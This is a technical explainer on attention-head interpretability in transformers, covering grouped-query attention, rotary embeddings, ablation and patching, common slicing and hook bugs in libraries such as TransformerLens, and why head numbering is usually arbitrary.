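# Telling learned function from architectural artifact in attention-head interpretability

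## How attention heads work and how an architectural artifact arises

An attention head is one of several parallel units in an attention layer of a transformer, the neural-network design behind most large language models. It reads from some earlier tokens (the words and word pieces of a text) and writes a result to the current token. Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized language model from Meta, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Researchers in this field often study one head at a time, and report that one attends to the preceding token, another copies names, and a third retrieves a fact from far back in the text.

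Engineers have begun to build on such findings. In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) identified the heads of a small Qwen model that mattered most for retrieval, kept full attention for those, and gave the remaining heads a more efficient mechanism. A wrong label on a head can therefore affect a model's design as well as a paper's conclusions.

Some regularities among attention heads don't come from learning. Engineers decide how many heads a layer has, what order the file stores them in, which heads share parts and how word order enters the calculation, and each decision leaves patterns in the numbers. An architectural artifact is a pattern that someone mistakes for something the model learned, when it actually comes from storage, labelling, the unit of measurement or a fixed design rule. Recognising one requires some knowledge of the arithmetic inside a layer.

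### One head, step by step

The model has a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to this vector. In Llama-3.1-8B the vector has 4,096 entries. An attention head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. Each has 128 entries in this model, according to the configuration in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025).

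The head then scores every token up to and including the current one. The score is the dot product of the current token's query and the scored token's key (the sum of their entry-by-entry products), divided by the square root of 128 to keep the numbers in a reasonable range. Softmax then exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive weights that sum to one. For example, two tokens with scores 2 and 0 have exponentials 7.39 and 1, so their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. These weights are called the attention pattern, and papers usually show them as a picture.

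Next the head adds up the value vectors in those proportions, 0.88 of one and 0.12 of the other. An output matrix expands the resulting 128 numbers to 4,096, and the layer adds them to the residual stream.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) separates two parts of what an attention head does. The queries and keys determine which tokens the head takes information from, while the value and output matrices determine what information it moves and in what form. A head can attend sharply to one token and still write almost nothing to the residual stream, so an attention pattern by itself is weak evidence of a function.

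In practice the code performs the last step for all heads at once. It lays the 32 result vectors end to end, which gives 4,096 numbers, and multiplies them by one large output projection, o_proj in common code. Elhage and colleagues showed that this equals a sum over separate heads. Cut the large matrix into one block per head, write Oᵢ for the block of head i, Vᵢ for its value matrix, xₛ for the residual stream at token s and Aᵢ(t,s) for the weight that head i gives to token s when the current token is t. Then:

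layer output at t = Σᵢ Oᵢ Σₛ Aᵢ(t,s) Vᵢ xₛ

We can speak of the contribution of head 7 because of this identity, which is exact as long as the cuts are made in the right places.

Later layers receive only the sum of the heads' outputs, so training constrains that sum but leaves the individual heads considerable freedom, which complicates head-by-head analysis. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* examines this in transformers trained on artificial sequences with several independent hidden factors, where theory specifies the right computation in advance. Some heads specialised in one factor. In other cases, several heads jointly handled a single factor or one head served more than one, and heads that looked uninterpretable alone added up to exactly the computation that theory predicts. Every head is a component of the architecture, but whether it is also a unit of function has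 to be tested case by case.

### Heads that share keys and values

In standard multi-head attention (MHA), every head has its own queries, keys and values. This slows text generation, because for each new token the hardware must load the stored keys and values of all the earlier ones. *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp et al., 2023) proposed grouped-query attention, which reduces this load by dividing the query heads into groups that each share a single key head and value head. MHA is the case with as many groups as query heads, and the older multi-query attention is the most drastic case, with only one group. On the largest model tested, eight groups cut the time per sample from 1.51 to 0.28 seconds, while the average score over seven datasets fell from 47.2 to 47.1. The groups were introduced for speed, and nothing in the design assigns a topic or a task to any of them.

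Suppose a layer has h query heads and n KV heads, and let r = h/n be the number of query heads per KV head. Counting from zero, query head i uses KV head j = floor(i/r), where "floor" means rounding down. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, writes the attention formula this way, and with the output block added it becomes:

Aᵢ(t,s) = softmax over s of (Qᵢxₜ · Kⱼxₛ) / √d

contribution of head i at t = Oᵢ Σₛ Aᵢ(t,s) Vⱼ xₛ

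Here d is the head dimension, and Qᵢ and Kⱼ are the query and key matrices. The subscripts carry the whole difference from MHA: Q and O belong to the query head i, K and V to the shared KV head j. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the 8B model 32 attention heads and 8 key-value heads, so r is 4. Query head 6, for instance, uses KV head 1, because 6/4 is 1.5 and rounds down to 1. Every layer has the same groups:

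| KV head | Query heads that use it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| 1 | 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| 2 | 8, 9, 10, 11 |
| 3 | 12, 13, 14, 15 |
| 4 | 16, 17, 18, 19 |
| 5 | 20, 21, 22, 23 |
| 6 | 24, 25, 26, 27 |
| 7 | 28, 29, 30, 31 |

The reference code in PyTorch's *torch.nn.functional.scaled_dot_product_attention* produces this arrangement by repeating each KV head r times in place, so that neighbours share.

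Heads 4 to 7 can still have different attention patterns, since each has its own queries, and each can write something different to the residual stream. But all four use the same 128 value numbers per token, so none of them can pass on information from the residual stream that V₁ drops.

Software can hide the sharing of KV heads. In the popular interpretability library TransformerLens, *transformer_lens.components.grouped_query_attention* stores one key matrix per KV head but copies it so that users see one per query head. Someone who compared the key matrices of heads 4 and 5 through that interface would find a perfect match and could mistake it for a discovery. Weight edits also need to account for this sharing. *Weight Patching* (2026) slices Llama-2-13B head by head, because each query head in that model has its own KV head, and slices Llama-3.1-8B differently.

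### Position as rotation

Nothing described so far depends on the distance between two tokens. Many current models add that information with rotary position embedding (RoPE), which *RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced. RoPE takes the entries of each query and key two at a time, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. It does not rotate value vectors. In the dot product of a query with a key, the two rotations cancel except for their difference, so position affects the score only through the distance between the tokens. For example, suppose a pair turns by one radian per token, and the query and key arrows have length 1 and point the same way before rotation. The pair then contributes the cosine of the distance to the score: 1 at distance zero, 0.54 at one token, and −0.42 at two. A head with 128 dimensions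 has 64 such rotary pairs, each with its own speed, and the designers fix both the speeds and the pairing before training. All heads get the same rotations under both MHA and GQA (*Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods*, 2026).

### Ablation, patching and circuits

Researchers can test whether a head matters by ablating it, which means removing its contribution by replacing its output with zero or with its average output over a dataset. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the average as slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning inside the network.

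Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves one head's output, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that head's output with the saved one. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, the head carries information about which landmark is meant. Both prompts are in English and about a building's location, so patching a component that handles only those shared features does not change the answer.

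Copying an activation from an altered prompt into the original run tests whether the component is necessary for the behaviour, while copying one from the original prompt into the altered run tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The results can differ because restoring a head alone achieves nothing if it works only in combination with another, and removing a head does no harm if another can do the same job. In some models, "backup" heads take over part of the work of a head that researchers have knocked out. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup made up for about 70 per cent of the loss.

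A circuit is a set of components said to carry out a behaviour together. The standard example is from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". The paper attributed the correct answer, Mary, to 26 heads in seven classes, and judged this account by its faithfulness, completeness and minimality. In general, a circuit claim means that the listed components suffice for the behaviour on a particular distribution of prompts. It does not cover other prompts, and often does not imply that the set is the smallest that suffices.

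Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, name three assumptions behind activation patching: that the chosen components account for all the causal pathways, that the patch does not activate a dormant parallel pathway, and that the metric measures the property of interest. None of the ten interpretability papers they audited had a section setting out such assumptions. The sample was small and hand-picked, so it is weak evidence of how common the omission is. But their general point, that a successful validation test does not by itself identify the mechanism, applies with some force to architecture. If an analyst isolates a piece that splits a head, that piece still carries part of a real computation, and removing it will still harm the model's performance. A large ablation effect therefore shows that something in the piece matters, but not that the piece is a natural unit.

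### Storage facts, design constraints and learned functions

A clean pattern among attention heads can come from how the software stores and labels the model, from a constraint the architecture placed on training, or from a function the model learned.

Storage is the easiest to illustrate. Suppose an analyst takes a script written for Llama-3.2-1B, whose heads have 64 dimensions, and runs it on Llama-3.1-8B, whose heads have 128. The script cuts the 4,096 concatenated numbers into 64 pieces, labeled heads 0 to 63, so each piece is only half of a real head. No error appears, because 64 divides 4,096. Pieces 0 and 1 rise and fall together, as do pieces 2 and 3, and the analyst wrongly concludes that heads work in pairs. A pattern that comes from storage moves or disappears when someone changes how the numbers are divided or labeled while the model goes on computing the same outputs. Head numbers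 are labels of this kind, so any claim that even-numbered and odd-numbered heads do different work calls for caution.

*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) reports a real example. Sheng and Fu compared two versions of a transformer with 128 heads per layer, one of them with three quarters of its weights held at zero. For each task, they listed the ten highest-scoring heads in each version and divided the number of heads on both lists by the number on at least one. The resulting overlap was 0.666, which looks like good evidence of a shared circuit, but nearly all of it came from how the code broke ties. Many heads had equal scores, and the code ranked them in the order it enumerated them. With ties broken at random, on the same graphs and scores, the overlap fell to 0.028. A separate scoring method that produced no ties at the cutoff gave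 an overlap of 0.006, compared with 0.005 for chance.

As an example of an artifact caused by a design constraint, suppose an analyst sets the values of KV head 1 to zero in some layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Query heads 4, 5, 6 and 7 then output zero, heads 3 and 8 in that layer are unaffected, and the model stops copying names correctly. The analyst reports a team of four name-copying heads. But these four heads are grouped together only because query head i uses KV head floor(i/4), which would be equally true in a model with random weights. The wiring does not explain why the damage affects name copying.

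A learned function produces different evidence. Suppose head 9 in a certain layer attends to the last unclosed bracket. When the analyst patches its output from a text with a square bracket into a text with a round one, the model closes with a square bracket, on prompts the analyst had not used before. Patching heads 8, 10 and 11 has no such effect, and because they share keys and values with head 9, the sharing cannot explain the difference. An untrained copy of the model shows nothing similar.

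A pattern guaranteed by the architecture may still do real work, because training takes place within the design constraint and can make use of it. This case is disputed, since one can also argue that such a pattern is uninformative about training and should be left out of the findings. *Round and Round We Go!* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) provides the best example. In Google's Gemma 7B, as in any RoPE model, some rotary pairs turn fast and others slowly by design. In the first layer, two of the sixteen heads stand out for their use of the fast pairs, and they attend by position, for instance to the preceding token. Value vectors, which RoPE does not rotate, lack the uneven profile that queries and keys show across the pairs. The architecture explains why the pairs differ from each other, but not why those two heads rely on the fast ones when the other heads in the layer do not.

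Venkatesh's own results are harder to classify as function or artifact. He compared Pythia models, which use MHA, with Qwen2.5 models, which use GQA, and counted how many heads he had to ablate, in order of importance, to do 80 per cent damage to a behaviour. At about 1.5 billion parameters, recall of facts that all models in a family knew took 50 ablations in Pythia and one in Qwen2.5, while copying of repeated sequences took 22 and six. He concludes that GQA concentrates circuits. Part of the difference may arise because one ablation can remove more of a layer in Qwen2.5. Each layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 query heads and two KV heads, so ablating one KV head, as he did in the first layer, cuts off half the query heads, whereas one head in the comparable Pythia model is a sixteenth of a layer. That KV-head ablation left factual accuracy at 0.017, but control ablations in other layers did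 no harm, so the sharing of KV heads explains how large the damage was but not why it occurred in that layer in particular. The two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, and Venkatesh acknowledges that only matched models, trained with and without GQA, would isolate the effect of the architecture.

So a constraint is not evidence for or against a claimed function. The sensible approach is to work out what the design guarantees, then see how much of the pattern is left to explain.

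### The questions to ask, in order

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes a checklist for circuit claims that includes necessity, sufficiency, held-out data, comparison with null baselines, and stability across random seeds and tie-breaks. Architectural questions belong ahead of most of these, since a perfectly stable result about half a head is still a result about half a head. A checker can take them in this order:

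1. Is the object really a head? The slice should match the model's head dimension and the right axis of the tensor, and the separate contributions should add up to the layer's actual output.
2. Does the pattern depend on a label? Renumber the heads, break ties at random, and see whether it is still there.
3. Which part of it does the design guarantee? For GQA this means writing out the groups; for RoPE, the rotary pairs and their speeds.
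4. Does the pattern survive a function-preserving rewrite, a change to the weights that leaves the model's output the same for every input?
5. Is it stronger than in an untrained model or in random groupings of the same size, and does it return in other training runs?
6. Does behaviour depend on it? Ablation and patching should use new prompts and controls of equal size, so that a KV head serving four query heads is compared with another KV head serving four.

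## Is the slice of the tensor really a head?

The output projection of Llama-3.1-8B takes in 4,096 numbers per token and returns 4,096. Both sets divide evenly into 32 blocks of 128, so a script that cuts either into "heads" runs without an error. The input blocks are heads, since the layer has only concatenated the heads' results at that point. The output blocks are groups of residual-stream coordinates, because each output number is a weighted sum of all 4,096 inputs and can include contributions from all 32 heads.

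### A layer with two heads

Take a toy layer with two heads of width two and a residual stream of four entries. For the current token, head 0 produces (1, 2) and head 1 produces (3, 1), so the output projection receives (1, 2, 3, 1). Let its block for head 0, O₀, have the rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 2), and its block for head 1, O₁, the rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, −1) and (0, 2). Then:

contribution of head 0 = O₀(1, 2) = (1, 2, 3, 4)

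contribution of head 1 = O₁(3, 1) = (3, 1, 2, 2)

layer output = (4, 3, 5, 6)

An analyst who wants to ablate head 0 should set the first two inputs of the projection to zero. Setting the first two outputs to zero does something else:

| Intervention | Layer output | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 3, 5, 6) | Nothing |
| First two inputs set to zero | (3, 1, 2, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 4), which is all of head 0 |
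| First two outputs set to zero | (0, 0, 5, 6) | (4, 3, 0, 0), which is part of each head |

The wrong cut leaves the 3 and the 4 from head 0 in place and removes a 3 and a 1 that came from head 1. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same mistake with "head 7" removes entries 896 to 1,023 of the layer's output, which are the same residual-stream coordinates in every layer. If one of those coordinates carries large values throughout the model, "head 7" may look important in layer after layer, even though the pattern comes from the coordinate.

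Interpretability code usually ablates a head through a hook, a function attached to one point in the model to read or change the numbers there. Attaching the hook to the attention layer's output is easy, but it is this same mistake. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found such a hook in an existing, unaudited ablation script and measured its consequences in GPT-2 small. Each prompt was four words, a full stop and the first three words again, so the correct continuation was the fourth word. Huang ablated each of the 144 heads in turn, once with the faulty hook and once with a hook on the input to the output projection, and recorded how far the log-probability of the correct word fell.

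The two sets of effects had a correlation of 0.057, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. The two methods' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative, the correlation was 0.001, and again the top fives did not overlap. The lack of overlap is weak evidence by itself, because two random sets of five heads out of 144 have none in common about 84 per cent of the time. The correlations are stronger evidence because they use every head. Huang tested only one family of models, but the error follows from the matrix arithmetic and would arise in any model with this kind of output projection.

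Because the layer's output is a sum over heads, removing the right slice removes exactly one head's contribution. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026), which studies why the first token of a text attracts so much attention, removes head 29 from layer 0 of Llama-3.1-8B this way. That head occupies inputs 3,712 to 3,839 of the projection. The removal is exact only in what the layer writes to the residual stream, because later layers respond nonlinearly to the change.

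### Head width and the order of the axes

Many scripts calculate the width of a head by dividing the model's width by the number of heads. This gives the correct width for Llama-3.1-8B (4,096/32 = 128), but designers can choose the two widths independently. In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, a study of Qwen and Gemma models, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) explicitly avoid the assumption by taking the head width from the model's definition. Suppose a model has a residual stream of 2,560 entries and 32 heads of width 128. Its output projection then has 4,096 inputs and 2,560 outputs. A script that divides 2,560 by 32 will cut slices of width 80, none of which matches a real head, and will miss the last 1,536 inputs.

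Developers of llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models, have run into the same ambiguity. Their change *llama : differentiate the KV dims in the attention* introduced separate widths for keys and values because some models do not derive them from the model width. It also deleted a variable for head width because its name didn't make clear whether it referred to a key head or a value head.

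The order of the axes matters too. A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of axes, and attention code often orders the heads' results by head first and token second. The code has to swap those axes before joining each token's results into one row. With two heads and two tokens, skipping the swap gives the first token a row of the right length, but the row contains head 0's results for both tokens and none of head 1's. *Fix MQA V2* (laclouis5, 2025) repaired a missing transpose of the output in a multi-query attention module of timm, a library of image models, along with a reshape that used the input width instead of the output width.

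### What counts as a head's output

Even with the correct slice, papers define a head's output differently. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) gives two definitions: the short vector that enters the output projection, and the long vector that results from multiplying it by the head's own block of the projection. The paper uses the short vector, arguing that the projection mixes all heads into a shared space. Elhage and colleagues use the long one. Both definitions are legitimate, since the long vectors remain exact, separate terms until the layer adds them up, but the two can rank heads differently. In the toy layer, head 1 is stronger when measured by the length of its short vector (3.2, against 2.2 for head 0), but head 0 is stronger when measured by the length of its long vector (5.5, against 4.2 for head 1). Anyone who claims that a head is weak or inactive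 therefore needs to say which vector they measured.

Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, encountered a third reading while auditing a method that attributes social bias to individual heads. The method's original description called the relevant quantity the head's value vector. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 query heads but only four KV heads per layer, so taking that description literally would yield four distinct scores per layer, when the method needs 28. Alam therefore indexed the input to the output projection by query head, in both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. GQA makes no difference there because each query head already has its own result.

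### Fused query, key and value weights

Comparing weights is also difficult because many models store a layer's query, key and value weights in one matrix, and model families order its parts differently. GPT-2 puts all the queries first, then all the keys, then all the values, so the default code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/model_bridge/generalized_components/joint_qkv_attention.py* (2026) splits the matrix into equal thirds. GPT-NeoX and StableLM models store the query, key and value parts of head 0, then those of head 1, and so on, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures.neox module*.

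Suppose a script cuts a head-by-head matrix with 12 heads into thirds. The first third contains 12 blocks of the right size, which the script labels query heads 0 to 11, but they are actually the queries, keys and values of heads 0 to 3. Blocks 0, 3, 6 and 9 are queries, and the other eight are keys and values. Comparing the blocks could then show that every third "head" belongs to a family, but this pattern would come entirely from the file format.

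fairydreaming and Szymczyk (2024), in *Add missing inference support for GPTNeoXForCausalLM (Pythia and GPT-NeoX base models)*, wrote the conversion that llama.cpp needs for Pythia. It reshapes the matrix into an array with the axes heads, three, head width and model width. Then it collects entry 0 along the second axis for the queries, entry 1 for the keys and entry 2 for the values, and joins the results in GPT-2's order.

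Under GQA, splitting a fused matrix into equal thirds fails whatever order the parts are in, because the key and value parts are smaller than the query part. With the dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, the matrix would have 4,096 rows for queries and 1,024 each for keys and values. The total, 6,144, is divisible by three, so the split would not raise an error. The first third would contain query heads 0 to 15, the second query heads 16 to 31, and the last all the keys and values. A model run on weights split like this should produce obvious nonsense, but someone who only compares matrices would not see that output.

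### Repeating KV heads in the right order

When code for GQA copies the KV heads to match the query heads, the order of the copies matters. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correct order repeats each head four times before moving to the next, giving 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 and so on up to 7. Tiling, which copies the whole sequence four times, gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 0, 1 and so on. Both results have 32 entries, so the shapes match and the program runs. But tiling gives query head i the KV head i mod 8 (the remainder after division by 8) instead of floor(i/4). The two agree only for query heads 0, 10, 21 and 31, so the other 28 get the wrong KV head. An analyst working from the tiled version would also report that heads 6, 14, 22 and 30 share keys and values, when they belong to four different KV groups.

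PyTorch has two easily confused functions for these orders, repeat_interleave for blocks and repeat for tiling. *[hotfix] update gqa impl* added a missing expansion step to a version of the Grok-1 language model and includes a comment that the new function is equivalent to repeat_interleave. Leaving out the expansion is a less dangerous mistake than tiling, because PyTorch normally stops with an error when it has to multiply 32 query heads by 8 key heads.

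TransformerLens repeats key and value heads in blocks, but it does so at different points for weights and activations. The stored key and value weights have the shape [n_key_value_heads, d_model, d_head], while W_K and W_V, the expanded copies that users see, have n_heads as their first dimension. During a run, keys and values start out as [batch, pos, n_key_value_heads, d_head], where batch is the number of texts and pos is the number of token positions. The library expands them to [batch, pos, n_heads, d_head] only when it computes the attention scores and the heads' results. For one text of ten tokens in Llama-3.1-8B, the shape changes from [1, 10, 8, 128] to [1, 10, 32, 128].

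The hooks for keys and values, hook_k and hook_v, come before this expansion. According to the source code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/grouped_query_attention.py* (2026), they expose eight heads unless the user turns on ungroup_grouped_query_attention. Entry 6 of W_K is therefore query head 6's copy of KV head 1, while entry 6 of hook_k is KV head 6, which serves query heads 24 to 27. A script that treats the two as the same head runs without error for indices 0 to 7, and comments in the code label both axes "head_index".

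The option dates from version 2.6.0, according to TransformerLens' *Releases*, and it determines which of two reasonable experiments a researcher runs by zeroing keys and values. With it on, every query head has its own copy of the keys and values, so zeroing copy 6 affects only query head 6. With it off, zeroing a KV head affects every query head in its group.

The library's newer interface, TransformerBridge, needs similar care. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists the key and value hooks with n_heads and does not mention GQA. The default code for fused matrices reshapes queries, keys and values with the same n_heads. If an adapter for a GQA model kept that default, it would split 1,024 key dimensions into 32 slices of 32, each a quarter of a KV head.

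Another option, use_attn_in, gives each head a separate copy of the layer's input, so researchers can change what one head receives. For a GQA model, TransformerLens' code for fused matrices would pass the first eight of the 32 copies to the KV heads. Changing copy 6 would then alter the queries of head 6 and the keys and values used by heads 24 to 27. The coverage report shows that the library's tests never ran this branch. Since version 2.11.0, the older interface has raised an error when use_attn_in is enabled for a GQA model, which is safer.

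Bugs of these kinds occur in public code, and maintainers fix them. For example, version 2.2.1 of TransformerLens corrected the projection of the attention result, according to the changelog in Safety's *Transformer-lens*. The bugs' effect on published findings is much less certain. The descriptions of these fixes don't list any paper whose conclusions changed as a result, and Huang does not identify the script that contained the faulty hook.

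### Testing the cut

The obvious test is to add up the supposed heads' contributions and compare the sum with the layer's output. If the projection has a bias, a constant vector added to every output, the sum must include it once. A mismatch larger than rounding error means something is wrong.

A match doesn't prove that the slices are heads. Any complete division of the projection's input will pass, including a division into half-heads. Kadir and colleagues write the layer's output as a sum over heads and then over the single dimensions within each head, and this finer sum is just as exact. In the toy layer, the two output blocks (4, 3, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 5, 6) also add up to (4, 3, 5, 6), although neither is a head.

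Their experiments also suggest that a single dimension of a head can be a poor substitute for the whole head. They trained detectors on either selected whole heads or a single dimension of one head to recognise prompts from which the model had to copy a domain name or an IP address. On data from a different source, the whole-head detectors scored at least 0.971 in all five models, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best single-dimension detectors scored below chance in three of the models.

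A stricter test uses the attention formula for GQA to compute each query head's expected contribution independently. The analyst then ablates the head and subtracts the new layer output from the old one. The difference should equal the expected contribution. In the toy layer, the correct ablation removes the expected (1, 2, 3, 4), while the faulty one removes (4, 3, 0, 0).

Huang built related checks into the code and ran them before every experiment. They confirm that the hook zeroes the requested slice of the projection's input and leaves all other entries unchanged, and that removing the hook restores the original output exactly. Another check shows that the faulty method's hook changes the model's predictions but not the projection's input.

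For GQA, the expanded and unexpanded versions of the model should also give the same predictions. In TransformerLens, this means running the same prompts with the ungrouping option off and on. The comparison should include an intervention, such as checking that zeroing KV head 1 in the grouped version has the same effect as zeroing copies 4, 5, 6 and 7 in the ungrouped one. Tiled KV heads would fail both comparisons.

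### Testing that the ablation happened

A hook can also do nothing. In an early experiment by Alam, an intervening analysis step silently detached the hooks, so the "masked" model was the original model. The resulting statistics looked just like those for heads that really have no effect.

Alam responded with a fidelity check, an idea Kendiukhov had already used in a study of gene-expression models. Before each masking run, the next-token distribution must differ from the original by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of more than 0.0001, and the generated text must change. This divergence is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ more. The threshold is low, since shifting the probabilities of two possible tokens from 60 and 40 per cent to 59 and 41 gives a divergence of about 0.0002. The observed values were 0.006 to 0.211 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.075 for Llama-3.1-8B. The mask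 also has to apply at every position during generation, because masking only the last token of the prompt removed almost nothing.

The check has limits in both directions. A head that truly does nothing on the chosen prompts will fail it even when the hook works, and inspecting the projection's input, as Huang's tests do, is the way to tell these cases apart. A hook in the wrong place, on the other hand, will usually pass, because removing an arbitrary block of the layer's output also changes the predictions. In the following table, "passes" means that the error goes unnoticed:

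| Error | Do the pieces add up to the layer output? | Do the predictions change? | Does the ablation remove the recomputed contribution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output block mistaken for a head | Passes | Usually passes | Fails |
| Half a head mistaken for a head | Passes | Usually passes | Fails |
| Tiled KV heads or wrongly split fused weights | Fails | Usually passes | Fails |
| Detached hook | Passes | Fails | Fails |

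The timing of the check also matters. In a later run, Alam's fidelity check passed but cleared the mask when it finished, just before the model began to generate text, so the experiment ran on an unmodified model. Alam discarded that run too. The code now checks that the mask is active at the start of every masking run and at intervals while the model generates.

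## Does a head's number mean anything?

A head's number is the position of its weights in the model's file. In Llama-3.1-8B, query head 6 of a layer is rows 768 to 895 of the query matrix and inputs 768 to 895 of the output projection. In most models, this position has very little to do with the head's function, because one can store the same network with its heads in another order. A paper that assigns a function to "the even heads" or "the last ten heads" assumes that position and function are related.

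### Reordering the heads of an MHA layer

An MHA layer's output is a sum over its heads. The term for head i is Oᵢ Σₛ Aᵢ(t,s) Vᵢ xₛ, and the only weights it uses are that head's own query, key, value and output matrices. If a permutation π reorders the heads so that place i gets all four matrices of the old head π(i), the term at place i becomes the old term of head π(i). Since π uses every head once, the new sum has the same terms in a different order, and the total is the same for every input. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) gives essentially this proof.

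In the toy layer with two heads, the contributions (1, 2, 3, 4) and (3, 1, 2, 2) add up to (4, 3, 5, 6) in either order. But each head's four matrices have to move together. If someone swapped the queries, keys and values but left the output blocks in place, the layer would compute O₀(3, 1) + O₁(1, 2) = (3, 1, 4, 2) + (1, 2, −1, 4) = (4, 3, 3, 6), and the third entry would be 3 instead of 5.

*Interfaces and Modules* (2026) includes a numerical check that uses an encoder, a second network that takes a model's weights as input. Swapping two complete heads left the encoder's summary of the layer unchanged to within 10⁻¹⁶, which is rounding error, whereas swapping a single coordinate between two heads changed both the summary and the layer's output.

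The proof requires the heads to stay separate until the output projection. *Motion-Compensated Weight Compression* (2026) points out that if any operation mixes heads earlier, the proof fails and only reorderings that respect the mixing remain valid. RoPE does not affect the proof because it applies the same rotations to every head.

The heads in a 32-head layer can be arranged in 32! orders, about 2.6 × 10³⁵, and under MHA the layer computes the same function in every one. Each layer can be reordered independently, so the design doesn't link head 6 of layer 10 to head 6 of layer 11.

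### Reordering under GQA

GQA allows fewer reorderings than MHA because the query heads in a KV group share a KV head. A reordering is safe if every query head still uses the same keys and values afterwards. This permits reordering the query heads within a KV group and moving a whole group together with its KV head. Both leave each term of the sum unchanged, so the proof for MHA also applies to GQA.

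In Llama-3.1-8B, an analyst can swap heads 4 and 5 by swapping their query matrices and output blocks, without changing any key or value. Swapping heads 3 and 4 in the same way would make the old head 3 use KV head 1 instead of KV head 0, so the layer would generally compute something else. The groups can be ordered in 8! ways and the heads inside each of the eight groups in 4! ways, which gives 8! × (4!)⁸, or about 4.4 × 10¹⁵, orderings in total.

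*More Value per Key* (2026) speeds up text generation by merging key heads in pairs. Because the order of the KV heads is arbitrary, the method can merge any two key heads, not just neighbours. It can compare all the possible pairings (105 for eight key heads) and choose the one with the smallest total merging error.

One permitted reordering swaps head 0 with head 1, head 2 with head 3, and so on up to heads 30 and 31. Every swap stays inside a KV group, so the reordered model gives the same output as the original on every input. But every head that had an even number now has an odd one. A division of labour between even and odd heads therefore cannot be a property of what the model computes, and could at most be a fact about one particular weight file.

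### Why training has no preference for even numbers

Such a pattern in a model file could still be real if training tended to put similar heads at alternate positions, but nothing in the usual training procedure favors that arrangement.

Before training, software normally draws the weights of all heads independently from the same random distribution, so every permitted reordering of the starting weights is equally likely. Suppose two training runs use the same texts and the same starting weights, except that the second run's heads are reordered. The two models compute the same function, so they have the same error, and each head has the same gradient as its counterpart in the other run. Adam, the most common kind of optimiser, updates each weight from that weight's own gradients and treats all positions alike. The second model is therefore still a reordered copy of the first after one step,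 and the same reasoning applies to every later step.

So training is as likely to produce any final arrangement of heads as any permitted reordering of it. The heads still generally end up different from one another, because their random starting weights differ. *Attention Head Specialization* (2026) analyses a small theoretical model in which two heads have to retrieve information marked by a feature that can be positive or negative. With too little training data, both heads learn the same attention pattern. Above a critical amount, each adapts to a different sign. Training does produce this specialisation, but swapping the two heads gives an equally good solution, and only chance determines which of them takes the positive sign.

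This argument is about probabilities, and it assumes identical initialisation and a symmetric optimiser. Both are standard, though a training recipe could depart from them. Large training runs also split the heads across several chips, which might introduce tiny rounding differences, but the split would normally separate blocks of neighbouring heads rather than odd-numbered heads from even-numbered ones.

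Researchers who compare separately trained models treat head numbers as arbitrary. Li and Shen pair up the heads of two models before averaging their weights. They match the heads by comparing products of each head's weight matrices, which describe what the head reads and writes.

### Where the number does matter

In a GQA model, query heads are assigned to KV groups by number, so two heads' numbers determine whether they share a group, but the group's own number is arbitrary.

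A stronger case is Attention with Linear Biases (ALiBi), a way to encode position that Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, proposed as an alternative to methods such as RoPE. ALiBi lowers the score of each earlier token by a penalty, equal to its distance from the current token times a number called the slope. Every head has its own slope, which the designers fix before training. Counting heads from zero, the rule for a layer with n heads is:

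slope of head i = 2^(−8(i+1)/n)

With eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down to 1/256. With 16 heads, they start at 0.71 and each is 0.71 times the one before, again ending at 1/256. The formula also covers numbers of heads that are not powers of two. With 12 heads, the slopes are 0.63, 0.40, 0.25 and so on, each 0.63 times the one before. Software may not follow the published formula for such numbers, so an analyst should take the slopes from the model's own code.

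No two heads in this sequence have the same slope. If someone reorders the heads' weights but not the slopes, each moved head gets a different distance penalty and the layer computes a different function. The symmetry holds only if the slopes move with the heads, which standard code doesn't provide for.

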